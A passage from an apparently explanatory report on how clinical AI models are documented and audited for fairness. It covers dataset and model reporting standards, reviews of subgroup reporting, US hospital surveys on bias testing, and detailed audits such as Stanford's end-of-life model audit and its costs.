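A hospital can also use a review as a rubber stamp. Kim and colleagues warn that it could choose a convenient group of patients or publish only the flattering results. They suggest independent registries, like those for clinical trials, where hospitals would register assessments and report their progress. If someone reads the entries, a registry would make it easier to notice when a hospital changed its plans partway through an assessment.

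Patients do not need to understand a neural network to say that a double-booked appointment would be useless to them, and 20 minutes is enough to explain what most models are for. But a panel would be unlikely to spot the faulty significance test in the Bern audit, so someone with statistical training has to check the figures before the panel relies on them.

Cost is a stronger objection to HEAAL than to the NHS workshops. A hospital has to repeat HEAAL for each model, even one that another hospital has already assessed, because patients, staff and working practices differ between hospitals. Sendak and colleagues accept that the necessary investment may be beyond most healthcare organisations. Kim and colleagues propose paying more for products that pass a rigorous assessment. They fear that hospitals wanting to prevent discrimination will otherwise avoid AI altogether, even when it would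 help patients.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's estimates for five workshops total £18,800 to £27,700, or roughly £3,800 to £5,500 per project, excluding staff time and venues. These figures are probably too high because they assume all 30 panel members are paid to attend all five workshops, while the plan has only 8 to 12 people at each. If ten people attended each workshop, and only those ten reviewed the developers' plans, the cost would fall to between £2,100 and £3,000 per project. Listening to patients is therefore fairly cheap. Most of HEAAL's cost probably comes from collecting data and testing the model in each group, which a hospital would have to pay for in any serious audit.

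## What documentation standards ask for, and what reviewers find

A hospital would have less testing to pay for if the developer had already documented where the data came from, what the label means and how the model performs in each group. Researchers and companies have published several voluntary standards for this documentation. Most cover a dataset, a model or a published study, and one covers everything from design to monitoring on the ward. Developers who follow them have to record some of the choices that fairness principles leave open, but they can still choose badly.

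### Datasets

A datasheet accompanies a dataset and explains who collected the data, from whom and for what purpose. STANDING Together applies this idea to health data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them.

Creators should list the groups in the data, explain how they defined them and name any groups they know to be missing. They should report how often a characteristic is recorded as "unknown" or "other", and whether missing values are more common in some groups. They should say who chose the labels and point out any at high risk of bias, such as medical cost used as a proxy for medical need. They should also document known differences in measurement. Pulse oximeters, for example, overestimate blood oxygen in people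 with darker skin, so a dataset can be inaccurate for this group even when no values are missing.

Such a document for the Bern data would record that ethnicity and income are absent and that neurological patients are the most likely to have no lactate measurement. A developer could then have known about both problems before training a model.

Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing only group totals where individual data could endanger people. In some countries, for example, a record of someone's sexual orientation could put them in prison.

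Before testing a model, people who use a dataset should name the groups that the model might serve badly. These can be defined by diagnosis as well as by race or sex. Users should then report performance for each group, with its uncertainty, and check other groups for unexpected gaps. If they adjusted the model to make it fairer, they should explain how and why, including whether the threshold differs between groups. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such adjustments, because research on them is unsettled. They also leave developers, evaluators and auditors to decide whether a gap is large enough to investigate.

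The recommendations came from a Delphi study, in which a panel votes on draft items over several rounds and the organisers revise the items between rounds. The three online rounds had 194, 106 and 71 participants. Dropping an item in these rounds required at least 75% of participants to vote to exclude it, and no item was dropped. At a two-day meeting, 26 people then voted again under a stricter rule, which required 70% in favour, and they removed three items and added one.

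The project's headline figure of more than 350 people from 58 countries counts everyone who gave input, and includes countries where someone only opened the draft online. *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a later summary, says all 350 took part in the voting, but the voters came from 25 countries. That is still a broad panel, but the difference matters because a voluntary standard gets most of its authority from the people who agreed to it.

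### Models

DIHI's *Model Facts* (2025), one of two model cards aimed at American hospitals, is a blank label from an innovation institute at Duke University. It has entries for the outcome definition, the settings where staff should not use the model, and who carried out any external testing. It also has separate entries for "model fairness monitoring" and "intervention fairness monitoring". For a sepsis alarm, a hospital could record sensitivity by group under the first and how quickly staff treat flagged patients in each group under the second. This separation is close to the distinction between model fairness and outcome fairness.

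The most useful entry begins "Discontinue use if". A hospital can complete it with a limit that an auditor can check, such as "sensitivity in any group is more than 10 points below that of other patients". But it could also write "staff lose confidence in the model", which would commit it to very little.

Duke's label is one institution's design, which anyone may copy and adapt, but it has been influential. According to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, a federal rule cited the label several times, and the institute then added entries for the 31 attributes that the rule required electronic record vendors to disclose from January 2025.

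The other card, the *Applied Model Card Template*, comes from CHAI, the coalition of American health systems and companies. "Fairness and Equity" is one of its three headings for key metrics, alongside usefulness and safety. Under each, the developer states the goal, result, interpretation and type of test, describes the test data, and explains how the result was validated. Another entry covers the stakeholders the developer consulted during design.

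A vendor could complete the fairness entries like this:

> Goal: similar performance for women and men. Result: AUROC 0.88 for both. Interpretation: no meaningful disparity.

A complete model card could report all of this accurately and still mislead the buyer. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so the alarm could catch 69% of cases in men and 43% in women at the threshold a hospital uses. The hospital can guard against this by asking for sensitivity at that threshold, with the number of cases in each group.

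Vendors and their customers negotiated what the card should contain. Healthcare IT News' *CHAI launches open-source healthcare AI nutrition label model card* describes eight months of work towards the minimum transparency that both sides could accept. CHAI's *Who we are* puts the membership at nearly 3,000 organisations, of which 75% are from industry and 218, or about 7%, are health systems. These figures don't show who had the most say over the card, but a minimum that vendors must agree to is unlikely to include what they least want to disclose.

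### Studies

Most clinical models first appear in a journal article, and TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for writing such articles. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced a 2015 version written mainly for older statistical models. Several of its 27 items mention fairness or differences between groups. The answers in the right-hand column below are invented, but an author could argue that each one satisfies the item's wording.

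| Item | What authors should report | An answer that would tell a hospital little |
|---|---|---|
| 3c | Known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups | "Outcomes are worse in deprived areas." |
| 8a | The outcome, the reason for choosing it, and whether its assessment is consistent across sociodemographic groups | "We used recorded diagnoses for everyone." |
| 14 | Any approaches used to address fairness, and the reasons for them | "None." |
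| 15 | How the developers identified any thresholds | "We chose the most accurate threshold." |
| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups | Results for women and men only |
| 25 | An interpretation of the results, including issues of fairness | "Performance was broadly similar." |

Item 23a is the most useful to an auditor because it produces numbers that someone can check. Item 8a is also valuable, because it would have required the developer of the health-cost algorithm to explain why the algorithm predicted cost, and a reader might have objected. But item 8a refers only to sociodemographic groups, so an author could follow it exactly without examining neurological patients, the group affected by the suspected fault in the Bern label. The dataset recommendations are better in this respect because they allow groups defined by diagnosis.

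The item on thresholds applies only to studies that develop a model, but a hospital testing a model it has bought needs the threshold just as much.

Collins and colleagues let authors move information to supplementary files when a journal limits words or tables. This is practical, but it allows equity results to end up where few people look, a habit Balagopalan and colleagues complained about. None of the 13 items in the separate checklist for abstracts mentions subgroups or fairness. Many busy readers see only the abstract, so they could miss a model's worst result even if it is properly reported.

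TRIPOD+AI also came from a Delphi study, with a stricter rule than STANDING Together's online rounds. An item normally needed support from 70% of respondents to go forward. The item on patient and public involvement got 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion at the final meeting, and it stayed in the guideline. Of the 200 respondents in the second round, 123 were in Europe and one was in Africa. Three described their field as patient representation. The organisers later held an unplanned meeting with nine patients and members of the public, and revised the draft for clarity.

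Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. Readers can judge a study with PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 questions about model development and 18 about evaluation. They cover the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. In the 2026 review *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, two people independently answered the questions on a scale from "yes" to "no". In the evaluation part, an answer of "no" or "probably no" pointed to a high risk of bias.

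Moons and colleagues define risk of bias as the potential for systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance, so a hospital that reads "low risk of bias" in a review cannot conclude from this that the model is fair. For example, if researchers carefully measure an alarm's sensitivity and find that it is 80% in men and 50% in women, their study can have a low risk of bias even though the alarm works much worse for women.

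The health-cost algorithm is another example. It predicted cost accurately, so a study reporting that accuracy could have been rated at low risk of bias. Assessors are more likely to catch the fault when they separately rate applicability, which is whether the patients, predictors and outcome suit their purpose. An assessor who wanted to find the sickest patients should have objected to cost as the outcome. This works only if the assessor starts from the hospital's purpose rather than the developer's.

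### The whole life of a model

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) criticises reporting checklists for covering how researchers describe a model but not how they should build and use one. The guideline has 30 practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. A group of 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on it over two years, with seven rounds of feedback.

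*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, lists practices including periodic audits for declining performance, user training, and logs of both the model's predictions and the clinicians' decisions. The logs would be the most useful of these for a fairness audit because they would show missed cases and whether staff responded to alarms equally often in different groups. This information doesn't exist until the hospital starts using the model, so no published article can supply it.

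### Which decisions end up in writing

The standards make developers or hospitals record many of the decisions that fairness principles leave open, but the coverage is uneven.

| Decision | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Groups to compare | STANDING Together: named before testing. TRIPOD+AI: "key subgroups" |
| Label | STANDING Together: who chose it and its risk of bias. TRIPOD+AI: definition and reasons. Model Facts: definition |
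| Metric | TRIPOD+AI: every measure, with reasons. CHAI's card: goal, result and interpretation |
| Threshold | TRIPOD+AI: how the developers identified it. STANDING Together: whether it differs between groups, if they adjusted the model |
| Monitoring after launch | Model Facts: separate entries for the model and the intervention |
| Largest acceptable gap | No item in TRIPOD+AI or STANDING Together. A hospital could put it under "Discontinue use if" in Model Facts |
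| Person who accepts the result | No item in TRIPOD+AI or STANDING Together |

For an auditor, the missing limit on the gap is the most serious omission, as it was with the Bern alarm.

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) proposes that each version of a model have a certificate stating the largest acceptable gap between groups, fixed before anyone looks at the results. The certificate would also give the definitions of the groups, the version of the test data, the threshold, the number of patients in each group and the counts behind each result. An outsider could recalculate every result from the certificate without seeing any patient's record.

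Alluhaibi also combines the certificates into a score called lifecycle equity debt. For one characteristic at one stage of development, the debt is

max(0, gap / acceptable gap − 1).

In the paper's example, the share of cases missed differs by 8.4 percentage points between racial groups before a correction and by about 2.1 points afterwards. If the acceptable gap is 5 points, the debt is 8.4/5 − 1 = 0.68 before the correction and zero after it. With equal weights, the score is the average, 0.34.

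This score rewards the wrong behaviour. A developer who never recorded the uncorrected model, or who set the acceptable gap at 9 points, would get zero for the same final product. Alluhaibi insists that the score should always appear with the subgroup results, and accepts that nobody has yet tested the whole framework. The certificate is the better idea, and a hospital could adopt it without the score.

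### How often researchers report these things

Alluhaibi also reviewed 87 publications from 2019 to August 2026 on bias in diagnostic models and scored each on ten items taken mostly from the standards above.

| Item | Share of the 87 publications |
|---|---|
| Names the characteristics it analyses | 100% |
| Gives the sample size of every group | 83% |
| Defines its fairness metric | 63% |
| Confirms that no patient is in both training and test data | 47% |
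| Gives uncertainty for subgroup results | 44% |
| Gives the threshold and how it was selected | 36% |
| Explains where the demographic data came from | 30% |
| Reports the effect of a correction together with its cost in accuracy | 25% |
| Tests combinations of characteristics | 22% |
| Describes a plan for monitoring fairness after launch | 8% |

The mean score was 4.6 out of 10. Five publications reported at least eight items and none reported all ten.

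These figures probably overstate how much the field reports. The review included primary studies only if they reported results by group, so almost all of them meet the first item. Without that item, the mean is about 3.6 out of nine. Alluhaibi considered 250 reports in full and excluded 92 because they had no results by group. Ordinary studies of diagnostic models, which are not about fairness, are likely to report less.

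In another respect the review may be too harsh, because it includes other reviews and methods papers, which had no model to monitor. The 8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many developers plan to monitor their models. Alluhaibi screened the titles and extracted the data alone and did not register a plan in advance, although a second person checked the scores. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays and skin images. Alluhaibi left out most studies that relied only on proprietary data, so the review provides little evidence about the products hospitals buy.

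The percentages on uncertainty and thresholds are the most worrying, because a reader cannot interpret a subgroup's sensitivity without both. Of 46 publications with usable figures, only 12 reported group sizes, uncertainty and, where the measure needed one, a threshold. For the other 34, an auditor would have to write to the authors before deciding whether a gap between subgroups was real.

Better reporting would not make all the results comparable. Alluhaibi examined five imaging studies that seemed similar enough to combine, but they measured different things. One compared sensitivity between groups, for example, while another measured how often a model wrongly labelled an X-ray as showing nothing abnormal. Alluhaibi rightly refused to average them. The standards let researchers choose their own metrics, so results will remain hard to compare unless those working on the same disease agree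 on a common one.

The larger 2025 review of fairness studies by Liu and colleagues also found basic gaps in reporting. Only 62 of its 467 studies (13%) said explicitly whether the model's predictors included characteristics such as race or sex.

Of the 435 studies of group fairness, only 14 considered calibration, so most did not show whether a predicted risk of 20% meant the same thing in each group. Of the 467 studies, 33 documented clinicians' involvement. Clinicians checked the model's output in 16 of these, took part in experiments on decisions in 12, and gave feedback to improve the system in five.

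Even studies in a professional society's journal may not follow the society's principles closely. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* (Smiley, Reategui-Rivera and colleagues, 2025) examined nine studies in a journal of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which has published principles for responsible AI. Five reported results for subgroups, two shared their data and code, and none cited ethical guidelines on fairness. Nine studies are too few for a reliable percentage, and some may have been published before the principles.

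These findings don't show that the standards have failed, because many of the reviewed studies predate them. TRIPOD+AI appeared in April 2024 and STANDING Together in December 2024. A fair test would compare similar studies from before and after, ideally in journals that enforce the checklist and journals that don't. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that researchers could use for this. The score measures how complete a report is, so an increase would be evidence of better reports but only indirect evidence of better models.

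### Complete reports and good models

Alluhaibi's score counts how many of ten items a developer reports. A model that misses half the cases in one group could therefore score ten, while a model that works equally well for everyone could score perhaps two because its developer published almost nothing about it. Alluhaibi warns against reading the score as a measure of quality, but a hospital comparing two products might be tempted to do so.

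Complete reporting is still worthwhile because it lets other people find mistakes. Hoche and colleagues published enough about the Bern alarm for an outsider to see that their significance test was unsuitable and that the sex gap might be zero. If they had written only that the model was "fair across sexes", nobody could have corrected them. However, the most open developers will attract the most criticism, which gives developers a reason to disclose less. Buyers can counter this by treating a missing result as a bad sign. Alderman and colleagues recommend something similar for datasets, which is to treat missing information about limitations as a limitation in itself.

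### A package insert for staff

Doctors and nurses rarely read a journal article before using a model. Roller and colleagues propose giving them something like the leaflet in a box of medicine. It would list the model's performance in each subgroup, describe the patients in the training data and warn about groups that were probably under-represented. Staff could use this information to decide when to override the model.

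Roller and colleagues' own results show both the appeal of this idea and its difficulty. One of their models sorts emergency patients in Germany by urgency. An insert based on their test might include these lines for the most urgent class:

| Patients | Share of urgent cases the model catches | Share of its urgent labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 21% |
| Men | 87% | 27% |
| Women | 85% | 16% |
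| Under 18 | 78% | 30% |
| Age not recorded | 67% | 36% |

The last line is useful because a nurse who reads it can make sure to enter the patient's age, or be more careful when the age is unknown.

The lines for men and women are harder to act on. The model catches urgent cases about equally often in both, but more of its urgent labels are wrong for women, perhaps because fewer women in the data were urgent cases. A nurse who remembers only that the model is "less reliable for women" may start to ignore its warnings about them. More women with real emergencies would then wait, and the insert would have created a disparity that the model didn't have. The insert should therefore include an instruction with the number, in this case to respond to every urgent label in the same way.

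The figures may also be wrong. When Roller and colleagues checked the triage labels by hand, about 30% were false. An insert could list every group, sample size and interval and still be unreliable, because its figures would measure agreement with bad labels. The insert should also report the labels' error rate.

The groups reported on an insert should depend on the disease. Another of the team's models, which predicts the failure of transplanted organs, did better for living donors than for deceased donors, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.70 and 0.53. Part of this gap may reflect how often transplants failed in each group, but a transplant doctor would want to know about it, and a standard list of race, sex and age would leave it out.

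Roller and colleagues accept that a biased model with clear warnings may help patients, especially where staff have no other decision support. They also warn that transparency must not become a substitute for fairness. An insert makes that substitution easy because it shifts the problem from the developer to the nurse on duty. Once the vendor has disclosed in the insert that the alarm misses half the failures in neurological patients, it can claim to have warned everyone and has less reason to fix the alarm. A hospital could accept such a warning for a fixed period, after which the developer must improve the model or lose permission for its use in that group.

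### Whether anyone uses the cards

The main objection to all these documents is that a developer can complete them without changing anything, which is true of the forms themselves. They can lead to change only if the developer finds a problem while filling them in, or if a reader rejects a model because of the information in them.

The first of these is plausible, because a team that has to calculate sensitivity for each group may find a gap it had not looked for, as the Bern team did with neurological patients. A label is much easier to fix at that stage than after hospitals have bought the product.

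The second depends on people reading the cards, and the public evidence for that is weak. In March 2025, CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* announced that 36 health systems and vendors were moving forward with its card, partly to simplify purchasing. The coalition now runs a public registry of completed cards, described in CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, which should make products easier to compare. But the announcement shows only that organisations intend to use the card, and the registry shows only that vendors have filled it in. Neither is evidence of whether a purchasing committee has ever turned down a model because of its subgroup results.

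Researchers could test whether a card's fairness section affects purchasing decisions by giving committees the same invented product with one of three cards: one with no subgroup results, one with good results, and one showing that the model misses far more cases in one group. If the committees approved all three equally often, the fairness section would not be affecting their decisions. Hospitals that use Duke's label could run a simpler check on themselves by counting how often a condition under "Discontinue use if" came true and how often someone then switched the model off.

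## Hospital surveys and reports of completed audits

A condition under "Discontinue use if" protects patients only if someone at the hospital keeps checking whether it has been met. National surveys indicate how many American hospitals say they check their models for bias. A few published audits show how much work a thorough check takes.

### How many hospitals test for bias

The American Hospital Association, a trade body, surveys hospitals every year about their information technology. In 2023, 2,425 acute-care hospitals gave usable answers about predictive models, and about two thirds of these hospitals used such models. Nong and colleagues analysed the answers in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. According to a summary from the University of Minnesota, 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

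A federal brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used the same survey but put the share testing for bias at 73%. This figure is higher because it includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models, while the 44% covers only those that tested most or all of them.

| Share of hospitals with predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
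|---|---|---|
| Tested any for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested any for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored any after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored most or all after launch | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals testing any model for bias hardly changed, so the growth seems to come from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more. In 2024, another 21% answered "don't know" about bias, which leaves about 5% who said they tested none.

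Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, put the share of hospitals that tested most or all of their models for bias in 2024 slightly lower, at 53%. They also counted hospitals whose models run outside the electronic health record, which probably explains the difference. Hospitals tended to do either all of the evaluation or none of it. For most or all of their models, 47% tested accuracy, tested for bias and monitored the results after launch, while 33% did none of these. This may be because a hospital with an evaluation team can do all three, but some respondents may also have given the same answer to all three questions to save time.

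In the 2025 survey, which covers more types of model, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 69% of 2,203 hospitals used predictive models and 77% used generative AI (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Chang and colleagues found that 71% used predictive models in 2024, but the questions and the treatment of "don't know" answers changed between the surveys, so the lower figure is not evidence of a fall. Richwine and colleagues studied adoption and did not report how many hospitals tested for bias.

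### Which hospitals test

The first column of figures below covers all hospitals in the survey, and the other two cover only hospitals that use predictive models.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive models, 2024 | Test most or all for bias, 2023 | Test most or all for bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 46% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 37% | 50% |
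| Urban | 81% | 47% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 41% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 45% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 35% | 43% |
| For-profit | 69% | 85% | 83% |

In 2024, belonging to a hospital system made more difference than size or location. The gap between system members and independent hospitals grew from 16 to 31 points in a year because the independent hospitals barely changed.

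However, independent hospitals are much less likely than system members to use predictive models. About 26 of every 100 independent hospitals use models without testing most of them for bias, compared with about 33 of every 100 system members. Patients at independent hospitals may therefore be more likely to go without a useful model than to encounter an untested one.

Money and expertise probably explain part of the difference. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own tools. Advisory Board (2025) describes a market research survey of 182 hospital leaders, in which large health systems devoted a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets to overseeing AI, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals, whose budgets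 were also smaller. This survey is weaker evidence than the national one, but their findings are consistent.

The for-profit figure is surprisingly high, possibly because a chain's head office gives the same answer for every hospital it owns. In that case, one team's work could count dozens of times.

### What a "yes" can mean

The survey question covers tests that use data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital in a large system could answer that all its models had been tested for bias even if nobody had tested them on data from its own patients.

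The question gives one example of a bias test, equal false positive rates, which the American Hospital Association (2026) kept in its latest questionnaire. But an alarm can pass this test and still miss more cases in one group, which is the more dangerous error. The invented alarm that caught 69% of the cases in men and 43% in women could have the same false positive rate in both. A hospital that ran only the suggested check would not find this gap, but could truthfully say it had tested for bias.

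The surveys do not cover which groups hospitals compared, how many cases they had or how large a gap they would accept. A hospital that found a large gap and ignored it gives the same answer as one that fixed the model. The latest questionnaire also combines monitoring of "accuracy, bias or impact" in one item, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy can answer yes.

One person, usually the chief information officer, answers for the whole hospital and may not know what clinical teams have tested. About half of hospitals did not respond in 2024. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, ownership and location, but could not adjust for the possibility that more careful hospitals are more willing to respond. Since hospitals also have little reason to understate their testing, the published shares probably overstate how many test thoroughly.

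In 2024, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check financial models. The comparison works only if each group in the hospital has a distinct job, since otherwise each may assume that another has done the test. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* recommends naming an owner for the audit and setting a minimum standard for each subgroup in advance, so that the model is not used in any subgroup where it falls short. None of the studies in that review had set such a minimum.

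These percentages apply only to American hospitals. A national health service might test a model centrally, so a low rate of local testing there could mean something different.

### A method for auditing a model

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for finding a model's weaknesses. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who reviewed 467 fairness studies.) The auditor starts with the clinical task, works out what could contribute to an error, and considers how each error would affect a patient. The tests include looking for patterns in the model's mistakes, comparing subgroups, and giving the model inputs designed to make it fail (adversarial testing).

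Applied to the Bern alarm, an audit might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Map the task | The alarm depends on blood pressure readings, a lactate test, a threshold and a nurse who responds |
| List possible failures | The lactate result is missing; drugs hide low blood pressure; staff treat silence as reassurance |
| Consider the consequences | Staff start treatment late, or check a patient less often |
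| Test | Read the records of missed failures; compare sensitivity by reason for admission; delete lactate results and see how the scores change |
| Plan a response | Keep existing checks for neurological patients; warn staff when the lactate result is missing |

The method depends on the auditor thinking of the right failures, so it helps to include a nurse who works with the alarm.

Oakden-Rayner, of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, and colleagues carried out a companion audit of a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports that sensitivity was lower than expected at the threshold chosen in advance, and that the system failed repeatedly under certain conditions. The team found these problems before any hospital relied on the system in caring for patients.

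### The Stanford audit

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit in unusual detail. The audit covered two models at Stanford that estimate a patient's risk of dying within about a year. Doctors can use the scores to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care a person wants near the end of life. One model was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, and the other was Stanford's own.

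The team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care. If the doctor said no, the team counted the patient as a case. They used this method because waiting to see who died would have taken a year or two.

| Setting | Model | Assessments | Cases | Flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
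| Primary care | Epic | 338 | 68 | 9% | 37% | 83% |
| Cancer wards | Epic | 150 | 105 | 21% | 27% | 88% |
| Cancer wards | Stanford | 114 | 79 | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| General wards | Epic | 305 | 133 | 11% | 20% | 76% |
| General wards | Stanford | 225 | 99 | 38% | 69% | 80% |

The comparison on the wards is biased towards Stanford's model, which looks far better there than Epic's. The team set the ward threshold at 45% for Epic's model and 25% for Stanford's, so Epic's would be expected to flag fewer patients. Doctors could also see the Stanford flag when they answered, and one of them sometimes consulted it.

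The scores also differed in age. The Epic scores for cancer patients all came from one day in June 2021, but the doctors' answers came between August 2021 and March 2022. Some scores were therefore about nine months old when the doctors answered, and a cancer patient's outlook can change a great deal in that time.

Lu and colleagues also conclude that both models predicted too few cases. On the cancer wards, there were three times as many cases as Epic's model predicted. But a doctor can be unsurprised by a death that was unlikely. Suppose ten patients each have a 40% risk of dying, and their doctor would not be surprised if any of them died. The audit would count all ten as cases, while a model that gave each patient the correct risk would predict four.

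### Which groups the models missed

Neither model's performance differed significantly by sex. The clearest ethnic gap was on the cancer wards, among Hispanic patients whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other". Epic's model detected 2 of 22 cases in this group, compared with 28 of 105 overall. It detected none of the 13 cases in men.

If the 28 cases it caught had been spread at random among the 105, the chance of missing all 13 cases among these men would be about 1%. This is good reason to investigate, but the team compared dozens of groups, so a few striking results were likely to arise by chance. The 13 cases are also hospital stays, so the same man could appear more than once.

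The team's 95% interval for sensitivity in these men runs from 0% to 0%, because the bootstrap resampled 13 cases that had all been missed. Lu and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend an exact method for small groups, which here gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 25%.

According to the abstract, both models had lower sensitivity in this group of men. For Stanford's model, this finding is based on two missed cases on the general wards. Lu and colleagues themselves consider results inconclusive when they are based on fewer than ten patients.

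The age gap in primary care is based on more cases, although the abstract does not mention it. Epic's model flagged 20 of 34 cases in patients over 80 and 5 of 34 in everyone else. Some difference is unsurprising because older people are more likely to die, but a clinic that relied on the flag would rarely have the conversation with a seriously ill 65-year-old.

Ten decision makers saw the results, and all said that subgroup performance would affect whether they used a model. Most had co-authored the paper, and Lu and colleagues do not report that anyone changed or stopped using a model as a result.

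### Hours and obstacles

The audit took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, or 344 hours in total, spread over eight to ten months. Analysis took 48 hours per setting and calculating the sample size took 15. In the two settings where it had to recruit doctors, the team spent nearly 50 hours per setting asking them for answers and organising personalised chocolates as a reward. This effort may have been worthwhile, since the team got answers for 89% of the requested patients in primary care and 76% on the general wards.

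About 40 of the audit's 115 hours went on writing and revising code and presentations, so Lu and colleagues estimate that repeating it would take 75 hours. In Richwine and colleagues' survey, hospitals with predictive models used them for about five purposes on average. At 75 hours each, auditing one model for each purpose would take 375 hours, or more than nine weeks of full-time work. Each round of audits would cost $37,500 at an assumed $100 an hour.

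Getting usable data was also difficult. Only certain employees could extract Epic's scores, and the team could not retrieve past daily scores. On the wards, the team lost about a quarter of doctors' answers for Epic's model and 45% for Stanford's when matching them to scores and patient details. Earlier checks had found that recorded race and ethnicity often differed from how patients described themselves. Eight of the ten decision makers named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits.

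*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes how a team at UC Davis Health, which serves 160,000 patients in California, audited its own model for predicting emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. The team compared the predictions with what happened over the next 12 months, so it did not need to question doctors, and broke down the results by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood deprivation.

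Recorded events are a better test than doctors' expectations, but the hospital has to wait a year for them. They also miss people who could not get the care they needed, so the model may appear to overestimate the risk of a group with poor access.

### Internal, vendor and independent audits

Stanford's staff were partly auditing their own hospital's model, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that internal audits may lack independence. The alternatives to internal audits have different weaknesses.

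| Auditor | Access | Incentives | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff | Local scores, outcomes and staff responses, but often not the vendor's training data | They want safe care, but may have to criticise a model their colleagues chose or built | The hospital decides, and may fear embarrassment |
| Vendor | The model and its training data, but local outcomes only if hospitals share them | A good result helps sales | The vendor can release only favourable results |
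| Independent auditor | Whatever the hospital or vendor provides | A bad result costs them little, unless they rely on the vendor for work | Academics benefit from publishing, but a contract may prevent it |

Vendor testing is not enough. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 in an outside test, far below its advertised performance. Different kinds of audit can complement each other. Outside researchers found the fault in the health-cost algorithm, and the manufacturer confirmed it in a much larger set of patients.

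Liu, Glocker and colleagues want users and developers to share responsibility for auditing. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu adds that health staff could use audit results to improve a model or withdraw it. Sharing responsibility makes sense because each side has information the other lacks, but each can wait for the other to act. A contract should therefore state who supplies the scores, who runs the tests and who pays for fixing the model.

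A federal requirement for record vendors to disclose details of their predictive models ends on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Contracts will matter more from then on. Checking a vendor's claims is already difficult without formal oversight of AI, according to 80% of hospital leaders in the survey that Advisory Board describes.

### Sharing the work between hospitals

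A small independent hospital may have no one who can run these tests. Nong has pointed to the federal regional extension centres as a model for shared technical help, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Those centres helped small practices and rural hospitals adopt electronic records.

At a rough estimate based on Stanford's hours, twenty hospitals that each audited the same model alone would spend about 2,300 hours. If a shared team spent 40 hours developing the code once and 75 hours at each hospital, the total would be 1,540 hours, a third less. At $100 an hour, each hospital's share would be $7,700.

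The cancer audit, where two doctors on the team provided all the answers, took only 43 hours, excluding development time. At that rate, the twenty hospitals would need about 900 hours in total, or $4,500 each. These estimates exclude legal agreements, data security and travel, and are for hospitals whose records are already in a common format, as Stanford's were. Audits at hospitals with older systems could cost much more.

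Sharing would also help with small samples, which local expertise cannot fix. Twenty hospitals, each with 50 cases in each of two groups, could together detect a sensitivity gap as small as about 5 percentage points, while a single hospital could detect only gaps of about 22 points or more.

The pooled result could still hide a failure at one hospital, for example if its laboratory reports lactate later than the others do. The shared team would need to check each hospital's inputs and missed cases separately. Someone at each hospital would also need the authority to switch the model off, which an outside team is unlikely to have. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched an AI certification in June 2026 for large systems and small rural clinics alike. A small clinic would still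 need staff or outside help to do the testing.

Lu and colleagues suggest treating audits as a running cost of a care programme, as hospitals already do with IT. A small hospital would then add its share of the audit cost to the price of a model before deciding whether to buy it.

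## Legal duties and certification

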